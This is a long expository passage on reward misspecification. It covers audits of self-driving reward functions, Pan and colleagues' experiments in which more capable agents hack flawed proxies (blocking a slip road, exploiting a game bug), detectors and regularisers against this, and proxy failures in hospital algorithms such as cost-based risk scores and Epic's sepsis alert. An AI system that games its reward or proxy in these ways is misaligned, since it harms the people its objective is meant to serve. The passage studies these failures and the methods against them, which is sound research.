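In a hypothetical 10 km trip, the total reward is 100 points for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 50/150, or one third, which means one successful trip for every two crashes. For each crash, the car then drives an average of 5 km in successful trips and 5 km before crashing, so driving is as good as staying parked at one collision every 10 km. Raising that distance to a million kilometres would require 99,999.5 successful trips per crash. Since each success is worth 100 points more than staying parked, the total for a crash would have to be about −10 million.

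The two reward functions that passed the parking test did badly on this one. The junction task's reward function allowed a collision every 110 metres, and LeTS-Drive's, the strictest of the nine, allowed one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Even LeTS-Drive's reward function allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

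The comparison is rough, but only a very large error could explain a 2,000-fold gap. LeTS-Drive's car averaged less than 5 km/h, and many collisions at that speed go unreported to police. The audit also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they invite readers to try other values.

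These figures are not the crash rates of the trained agents. In the invented example, a crash scores 150 points less than a success, so the agent still has a reason to avoid one. The low penalty matters when avoiding a crash means losing points elsewhere. The agent would take an extra 1% chance of crashing for any gain of more than 1.5 points, such as from a slightly faster trip.

Knox and colleagues audited research code, most of it for simulators, so their figures do not describe commercial cars. Companies that run driverless taxis rarely publish their reward functions, and a learned policy in such a car may be only one part of a system with separate safety rules. The audit is evidence about how researchers write reward functions, and about what could go wrong if someone copied one into a real car.

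### Penalties that stop a car from moving

Researchers have a practical reason for keeping crash penalties small, which is that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Suppose an agent that is still learning crashes on half its trips. With the invented reward above, it averages 25 points per trip, so it keeps driving and can improve. If a crash is worth −10 million points, it averages about −5 million per trip, and it learns to stay parked because that scores higher.

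*DriveMind* (2025) reports on two agents whose reward consisted only of a penalty for collisions. They gained nothing by moving, so one tended to stay still and the other settled at nearly zero speed. A third agent, trained with large safety penalties and a reward for smoothness, gave a comfortable ride but often drove too cautiously.

Knox and colleagues reply that the best crash penalty for teaching an agent depends on how well it already drives, but the true reward should not. They suggest either starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty would then be temporary reward shaping and would not change which policy is best once training ends. This answer is sound in principle, but they did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work.

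### Loopholes and trial and error

The best-known loophole lets an agent collect the same reward for progress repeatedly by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues found no loophole as obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious flaw in the reward from Roach, a popular earlier system for CARLA. The reward includes points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns all of these points without any risk. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones, and some of the agents they trained with this reward learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to make it more likely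 that the light would be red when they arrived.

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the terms or their weights by trial and error. This removes the faults that show up in tests, but may leave others that appear only on different roads. It may also fit the reward to one learning algorithm or to a short training run, which would make comparisons with other algorithms unfair. Serena Booth and colleagues tested for this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that experts did overfit reward functions to the algorithm they were using.

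Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to tune hints that are separate from the true reward, and they can change the true reward itself if watching the agent has taught them something about what they want. For example, a designer who sees a car brake late and realises that this would frighten passengers has a good reason to add a term for it, but slow learning is not a good reason to raise the weight on speed.

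### Three attributes that resist a formula

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a better reward function themselves. They began with progress, which looks easy to measure as the share of the route completed in each step:

$$\text{progress}_t=\frac{\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t}{\ell_0}$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the length of the route that remains at step t, and ℓ<sub>0</sub> is its length at the start. The shares add up to 1 over a completed trip. But a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores an average of 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. The authors would much rather use the second taxi. A better formula would need to account for what a passenger can do at each stopping place and how much arriving matters to them. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there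 for a snack, and the car usually has no information about the purpose of the trip.

A reward function could measure obedience to the law by the penalties for breaking it, but these include fines, hours in court and possibly time in prison, which have no common unit. The penalties also leave out harm to other people. If the designer adds that harm, some of it may already be in the collision term. The car would also need the traffic laws and penalties for each region.

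Passenger experience is hard even to define. A driver who brakes late may stop safely but still frighten a passenger who can't tell whether the driver has seen the danger. Ratings after each trip could capture this, but people report their own experience unreliably and would tire of the questions. Repeat bookings may be a better sign, though they also depend on the fare and what other transport is available.

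Official statistics are of little use for these attributes. Miles per disengagement, for instance, combines distance with only one kind of unwanted event. Designers can use the value of a statistical life to price fatal risks, but they would still have to set a price for a frightening ride.

### The 2024 review

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms in older and newer driving papers into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. At least seven of those papers were also in Knox and colleagues' audit, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

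The reward functions had problems in every category. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a low-speed scrape counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Many papers measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so an agent could earn reward while driving away from its destination. Nine papers left out comfort, and two others penalised hard braking, which may be necessary for safety. None of the papers adjusted the reward to the driving context, and they consistently left out fuel and other costs.

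Most of the papers used a plain sum of the reward terms. Such a sum can still give safety and progress different weights, because the weights can be hidden in the units. LeTS-Drive's reward, for example, is a plain sum, but its collision term multiplies the square of the car's speed by 1,000. Abouelazm and colleagues are therefore not quite right to object that a plain sum weights safety and progress equally. Their more general complaint still applies, since a reader can't easily tell from such a sum how much safety counts.

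For safety, they recommend a penalty that depends on the severity of a collision, plus a continuous penalty for risk, such as one that grows as the time to a predicted collision shrinks. Under Knox and colleagues' first check, the risk penalty could count as shaping, because it penalises a situation that often comes before a crash rather than the crash itself. But a near miss can frighten people, so part of the penalty measures a real harm. A designer who uses it would need to decide how much of it is shaping.

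The review found no established method for validating a reward function, apart from Knox and colleagues' eight checks, which people have to do by hand. It suggests using software that generates dangerous traffic situations as a first step towards an automatic test.

### Newer reward designs

Since the review, some researchers have made their rewards much simpler. Jaeger and colleagues reward an agent only for completing its route:

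$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

RC<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route covered in step t, so the agent can earn at most 100 points per trip. Each p<sub>i,t</sub> is a factor between 0 and 1 that cuts the reward while the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as a speed limit. A collision ends the run, and T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light.

Because the total reward is limited, a car can't collect endless reward by waiting at lights. On a CARLA benchmark that scores route completion and reduces the score for each infraction, Jaeger and colleagues' agent scored 64 out of 100, while Roach scored 22. In another comparison, they quadrupled the data in each training update. With Roach's reward, the score fell from 34 to 2 because the agents had settled into not driving on many routes, so small crash penalties don't guarantee that a car will learn to move.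 With the simpler reward, the score rose from 21 to 38.

The simpler reward still fails the parking test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and loses 1, for a total of 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty, T, small so that the agent would not learn to avoid driving. They point out that the highest possible total requires finishing the route without an infraction, as the highest benchmark score does. But a real agent will sometimes crash, and under this reward even a very dangerous car earns more by driving than by staying parked.

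Some newer work uses *self-play*, which trains a driving agent in traffic made up of copies of itself. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. It can carry on after a collision, so a trip with one collision that still reaches the goal earns 0.25 points, more than staying parked.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) varies the crash penalty between agents by drawing its weight at random from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.5, a collision at 10 metres per second deducts 1 point, as much as an agent earns by reaching four waypoints. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the weights also vary between agents in training, and the designer fixes them at deployment. The designer can therefore choose how cautious a car should be after it has learned to drive,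 but this choice is limited by the range of weights used in training.

Other designs take part of the reward from examples of driving. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) rewards a car for staying close to the path of a simulated expert, with separate penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving, because agents that only maximise a written reward may behave in ways that people on the road can't predict. A car trained with any reference policy may pick up bad habits from the drivers it imitates.

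*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses an older style of reward, which adds terms for distance and speed and subtracts points for leaving the centre of the lane.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model wrote reward functions for a racing game from written instructions. A second model that can interpret images compared the resulting driving, and people gave feedback. The agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program. Peter Stone worked on both this paper and the 2021 audit.

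Automating the search for reward functions makes it faster, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) judges reward code for driving by the share of tasks completed. If a task can count as completed despite a rough ride or a near miss, the search can select reward code that allows either.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how iterative reward design can go wrong in simulated robots. It compares six published methods and finds that later rounds mostly adjust the weights in a sum, as human designers do. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 policies for humanoid robots, nine received at least three quarters of the available reward, but two raters,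 who were also co-authors of the paper, found the movements of all nine unnatural.

Another approach is to measure how well a reward function agrees with people before anyone relies on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the order-of-preference check into a number by comparing a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking the reward function implies. The number can be misleading if the person's answers don't reflect what they want. It also depends on which behaviours they compare, since a set without crashes can't test the crash penalty.

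An agent could also treat its reward function as incomplete from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If a designer tested a car only on dry roads, the reward function is poor evidence of how they would want it to drive on snow. The car can then consider several possible objectives that fit the written reward equally well and choose a route that is acceptable under all of them, such as one that avoids the snow.

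## Experiments in simulators

Knox and colleagues' audit found reward functions that rank trips in the wrong order, but researchers can't tell from a wrong ranking what a trained agent will do. They can find out in a simulator by writing down two reward functions, treating one as the true reward and the other as the proxy, training an agent on the proxy and scoring its behaviour by both. Nobody can do this on a real road or hospital ward, because the true reward isn't available there as a formula.

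### Nine flawed rewards

People had already reported reward hacking in many individual systems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied it systematically, using four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, an agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the Covid-19 task, it can raise or lower restrictions by one stage a day, on a five-stage scale, for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the insulin task, it doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth task is the Atari game River Raid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

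Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and sorted the flaws into three kinds. A proxy with the *wrong weights* includes everything in the true reward but gives some parts too much or too little weight. A proxy with the *wrong concept* uses different attributes to represent the same goal, such as average speed to represent a lack of congestion. A proxy with the *wrong scope* measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

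| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
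| Covid-19 | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| River Raid | A penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them with a sudden change in behaviour. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did so, compared with three of the four with the wrong concept. This might mean that designers should worry more about what a measure includes than about its exact weights, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to be sure, and a large enough error in any weight can matter. In the Covid-19 task, the proxy omits political cost, which Pan and colleagues count as a wrong concept.

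### What happens as agents improve

The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and, with the five harmful proxies, less true reward. Pan and colleagues use the term *phase transitions* for sudden falls in true reward, which happen when the network passes a certain size and the agent no longer behaves acceptably. Extrapolating from the results for smaller networks would not have predicted these falls.

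They also tried three other ways of making an agent more capable, each in one task:

- **Training time.** In River Raid, longer training on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one.
- **Precision of action.** In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
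- **Quality of observation.** In the Covid-19 task, testing more of the population gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. Its proxy reward was again similar, and its true reward was slightly lower.

The River Raid result means the count of five depends on how the agents are improved. Longer training with that proxy caused harm, but the table lists it as harmless, presumably because larger networks caused none.

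The traffic and Covid-19 results are more worrying for an operator. Someone who fitted a better valve or sensor and watched only the proxy would have seen almost no change while the outcome got worse. However, the evidence is limited to one task for each kind of improvement.

### The merging car

In the traffic case that Pan and colleagues describe most fully, the agent controls cars on a slip road that joins a motorway. For each car, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately in front and behind, then chooses an acceleration. The true reward is higher for shorter journey times and gentler acceleration, and the proxy replaces journey time with average speed.

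Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to block the slip road, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of this task. The motorway cars no longer had to make room, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars stopped on the slip road, the average speed rose.

An invented example shows how the two measures can give different results. There are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, and each has 2 km to travel.

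| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 25 m/s | 28 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 26.7 m/s |
| Average journey after ten minutes | 80 s | 97 s and rising |

Speed cannot fall below zero, so one stationary car can lower the average speed only by a fixed amount, and a small gain for 20 other cars outweighs that loss. Journey time has no upper limit, so in this example stopping shortens the average journey only if the wait lasts less than about three minutes.

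It is unclear why only the larger networks found this strategy, since stopping is easy. A developer who tested a small agent would have seen it merge sensibly and might have concluded that average speed was a good enough measure.

### Insulin and its cost

In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical score of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost of the treatment, made up of emergency visits at $1,350 each and insulin at $0.32 a unit:

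$$\text{cost}=1350\,v+0.32\,u$$

Here v is the expected number of visits and u is the number of units. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. This is slightly surprising because insulin lowers blood sugar. The larger networks probably timed their doses better. Pan and colleagues calculated that the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

Avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin. If a treatment used ten more units a day, the extra insulin would cost $1,168 a year, so the treatment would have to prevent almost one visit a year to pay for itself. It could not save that much for a patient who rarely needs emergency care.

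Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether cost is the true objective. Pan and colleagues take the position of a patient who is short of money and would choose the cheapest treatment. Some Americans with diabetes do use less insulin than their doctors prescribe because they can't afford it. But the formula values an episode of severe low blood sugar at the price of the emergency visit and leaves out the fear, the injuries and the risk of death. If one episode in 10,000 were fatal, the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life would add $1,420 to the cost of each episode, more than the price of the visit. A patient in England, who gets insulin free, would have no financial reason to prefer the cheaper treatment.

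Most doctors would probably say that the larger network gave better care. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the roles, making health risk the true reward and cost the proxy, and they also found reward hacking. The two experiments are good evidence that optimising for either cost or health can worsen the other, but they don't show which a patient should prefer.

The Covid-19 case has a similar difficulty. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was better for health and the economy as measured by the proxy, but it scored badly on the true reward because strict rules are unpopular when hospitals still look quiet. People might disagree about whether this was good policy, depending on how much weight they give to its popularity.

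### Correlation and detection

Reward hacking happened even though these proxies were positively correlated with the true reward in most cases. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs, once for an agent near the start of its training and once for the version with the highest proxy score. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high.

The only negative correlation was for average speed in the merging task. This is compatible with the positive correlation Laidlaw and colleagues found for human-like driving, because the correlation depends on the behaviour that produced the rewards.

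Pan and colleagues then tested whether software could detect a harmful policy without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably. As the suspect policy ran, the detector compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action and computed a score from the differences. One version used the average difference over the run, and another used the range from the smallest to the largest.

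Each result below is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%. "Jensen–Shannon" and "Hellinger" are two formulas for measuring the difference between two probability distributions.

| Task and flaw | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
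| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Lane bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Covid-19, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The third did best on the two tasks where the others were weakest, but an engineer would have to know the kind of flaw in advance to choose it. The figures are also imprecise. The Covid-19 test used only 13 policies, so moving one policy in the ranking could change the result by up to 17 percentage points. The test was probably easier than real monitoring because one of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

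### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of looking for bad policies afterwards, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent them during training. Their method maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

J(π, R̃) is the expected proxy reward, χ² is the measure of changed behaviour used in their theoretical bound, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this with a simpler penalty based only on the agent's choice of action in each situation, not on which situations it gets into. The reference policies imitated a model of human driving and a standard insulin controller. The table gives true rewards in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

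| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on actions and situations | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in both tasks. Adding the full penalty prevented this and gave roughly 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the insulin task, training with the simpler penalty did slightly worse than the reference policy, as one would expect if small changes in each dose add up to a large change in blood sugar.

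The method was less successful in the Covid-19 task. Training with the same full penalty scored −11.17, only slightly better than the reference policy's −12.26 and far below the −2.65 from training on the true reward. The reference policy imitated a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies. The best strategy was probably very different from all of them, so the penalty discouraged it too.

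These scores are also for the best value of λ, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by comparing true rewards. A hospital or taxi firm couldn't make that comparison, and a poor choice of λ can greatly lower the score. In traffic, the agent scored about −54 with a quarter of the best λ, almost as bad as with no penalty. In the insulin task, the agent scored −113 with five times the best λ, well below the reference policy. A stronger penalty should have kept the agent closer to that policy, so training had presumably become unstable.

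### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues train an agent to perform well under the worst true reward consistent with the proxy's correlation r. In each round, their *max-min* method calculates this worst-case reward for the current policy, then updates the policy to score higher on it. They compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and with a version of that method in which the network that estimates χ² is trained for longer.

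This table gives worst-case scores in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, which scores zero. The traffic scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, because the reference policy scored differently.

| Policy | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst case | Insulin, true reward (thousands) | Insulin, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 |
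| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −19,600 | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| The same, with longer training for χ² | −799 | −13,500 | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

Max-min had by far the best worst-case scores. On the true reward, it did worse than Laidlaw and colleagues' original method in traffic and slightly better with insulin. Accepting the lower traffic score in return for better worst-case scores is reasonable for someone who doesn't trust the proxy, since the true reward in the table is only one of many that the agent might have faced.

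All the worst-case scores are negative, however, so none of these policies is guaranteed to be better than the reference policy, although all of them turned out to be. The scores also leave out any time an agent spends in situations the reference policy never reached. In traffic, the policy from Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent about 0.04% of its time in such situations, and the researchers detected none for the max-min policy.

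Longer training brought the χ² network's error below 0.2. In the original traffic experiment, its error had stayed at about 1.4, no better than guessing. The original method may therefore have worked in traffic for some reason other than the one the theory gives.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of max-min that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes. This assumption rules out many far-fetched worst cases. In traffic, the policy's worst-case score over such sums was +0.20, a small improvement on the reference policy. When they let the worst case use journey time, which the proxy had left out, in place of speed, the score fell to −0.12. The ordinary max-min policy scored −0.06 in both tests. Knowing the attributes therefore helps, but the extra protection disappears if the list is wrong.

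The max-min method is also sensitive to the value of r that the designer assumes. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Seven of them in the traffic task and six in the insulin task produced a policy with less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, and this picked a good value in both tasks. But a higher r makes the worst case milder, so scores at different values of r are not strictly comparable, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r.

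### A simulated chemical process

Chemical plants need limits that hold at every moment, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* points out that these limits usually have to hold during training as well as afterwards. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and standard methods don't guarantee that it will stay within the limits either during or after training.

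A common approach is to put the safety limit into the reward. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), an agent controlling a simulated polymer reactor earns points for approaching its targets and loses 1,000 if the reactor enters a dangerous state. The agent would therefore accept a 1% chance of that state for any gain of more than ten points. The paper defines the dangerous state as a temperature below −50°C and calls it thermal runaway, although a runaway reaction normally overheats. Unless the definition is just an error in the text, the agent is penalized when the reactor gets too cold instead of when it overheats.

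The alternative is to restrict what the agent can do. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compares agents that control a simulated batch process directly with agents that only adjust the settings of an operating recipe, the sequence of steps engineers use to run a batch. In tests from 50 starting conditions, the agent with direct control broke the process limits in 1.54% of all states, while the recipe-based agents never did. Training for direct control was also unreliable, with only two of 58 agents breaking the limits in less than 5% of states.

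This favours restricting the agent, but it isn't a clean test of penalties against hard constraints, because a recipe also contains engineers' knowledge of how to run the process safely. The agents may have benefited from that knowledge as much as from having fewer options. Fifty batches without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6%, which is far too high for a limit that protects people.

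### What a simulator leaves out

The finding that five of nine proxies were harmful does not show how often real performance measures fail, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise adjusted their training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it does not show how common the problem is. The three groups' results are also not independent, because the later two groups reused Pan and colleagues' tasks, and Liu and colleagues started from Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policies.

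An agent also learns the simulator's mistakes. Some River Raid agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game carried on, which earned them a high score for surviving without shooting. That mistake was obvious, but a mistake in how a simulated body absorbs insulin would be much harder to notice, and a policy that relied on it could look excellent until it was used on a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the original version of the diabetes simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials, but not for trials in people.

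Simulated people are also more patient than real ones. The drivers in the traffic task follow a formula that adjusts their speed to the car in front. If a car stops on a slip road, the drivers behind it wait for ever, whereas real drivers would sound their horns, drive around it or call the police. The real harm might be smaller than in the simulation, or it might include a crash.

The most serious gap is the attributes that nobody thought of. The political cost of restrictions could count against an agent only because the simulator's programmers had included it. If a traffic simulator contains no cyclists, a policy that endangers them will score well on both the proxy and the "true" reward, and further simulation will not reveal the problem.

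## Studies of patient records

Patient records include outcomes that a simulator's programmers may never have thought of. Researchers can compare the quantity a health algorithm predicts with other outcomes recorded for the same patients. Some have also used records to design new treatment policies, which is harder because the records cover only the treatments doctors chose to give.

### Cost in place of illness

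Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

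The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs for the next year. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurers already record it and sicker patients usually cost more. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

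Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and looking at blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

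Equal costs hid this difference because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients. Suppose full treatment costs $2,000 a year for each condition. A patient with four conditions who gets full treatment costs $8,000, and so does a patient with five who gets only 80% of the treatment they need. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly would give both the same score.

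Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport or time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors may treat them differently. The records could not show how much each factor contributed.

The count of conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. People who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap could be larger than the one in the study.

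### Changing the prediction

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cut-off were presumably also sicker than some above it. It also used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction. The much-quoted 46.5% is therefore not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

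A more realistic test compared three new algorithms that used the same information, again without race, to predict different things. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each algorithm gave the highest scores.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
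| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest predicted need. Predicting avoidable costs, such as those of emergency care, may suit a hospital that wants to save money, because programmes of this kind save mainly by preventing emergencies. But all three algorithms rely on the assumption that the patients with the highest predicted need will gain the most from extra help. Someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less than someone with one that is out of control.

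Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This shows that the scores became a better guide to illness, but it does not show whether anyone's health improved.

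### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which sepsis developed. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

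A false alarm takes up a nurse's or doctor's time and may lead to unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics. Staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore the alert. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge whether an alert's benefits outweigh these harms. Software that never gave an alarm would have been correct for 93% of the stays at Michigan, because only 7% involved sepsis.

### Net benefit

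*Net benefit*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, gives credit for true alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP is the number of true alarms, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of patients. The threshold t is the risk of sepsis at which a doctor considers checking a patient and not checking them equally good. If t is 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the doctor would accept nine unnecessary checks to find one case.

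Suppose an alert gives 50 true and 150 false alarms among 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.15 × 1/9, or 0.033. An alert that found 33 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms would have the same net benefit.

An alert should also do better than the simplest alternatives, which are checking every patient and checking nobody. Checking nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The next table compares the alert in the 2021 study with checking every patient.

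| Threshold, t | Unnecessary checks worth making to find one case | Net benefit of the alert | Net benefit of checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.004 | −0.037 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.006 | −0.098 |

The alert was better than checking everyone or checking no one only when the threshold t was between about 5% and 12%. Below that range, checks are so little burden that a hospital might as well check everyone, and above it, they are enough of a burden that it should turn the alert off. The upper limit is the share of alarms that are true, because the formula is positive only when that share is greater than t.

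An alarm counts fully towards net benefit even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified in the 2021 study, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If only these count as true alarms, and alarms for the other patients with sepsis count as neither true nor false, the net benefit at a 10% threshold falls from 0.004 to −0.013. A hospital therefore needs to decide what the alarm should add to its doctors' judgement before calculating net benefit.

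### The second version

Results from other tests of the first version varied widely. A common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The test sites included two county emergency departments, which Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

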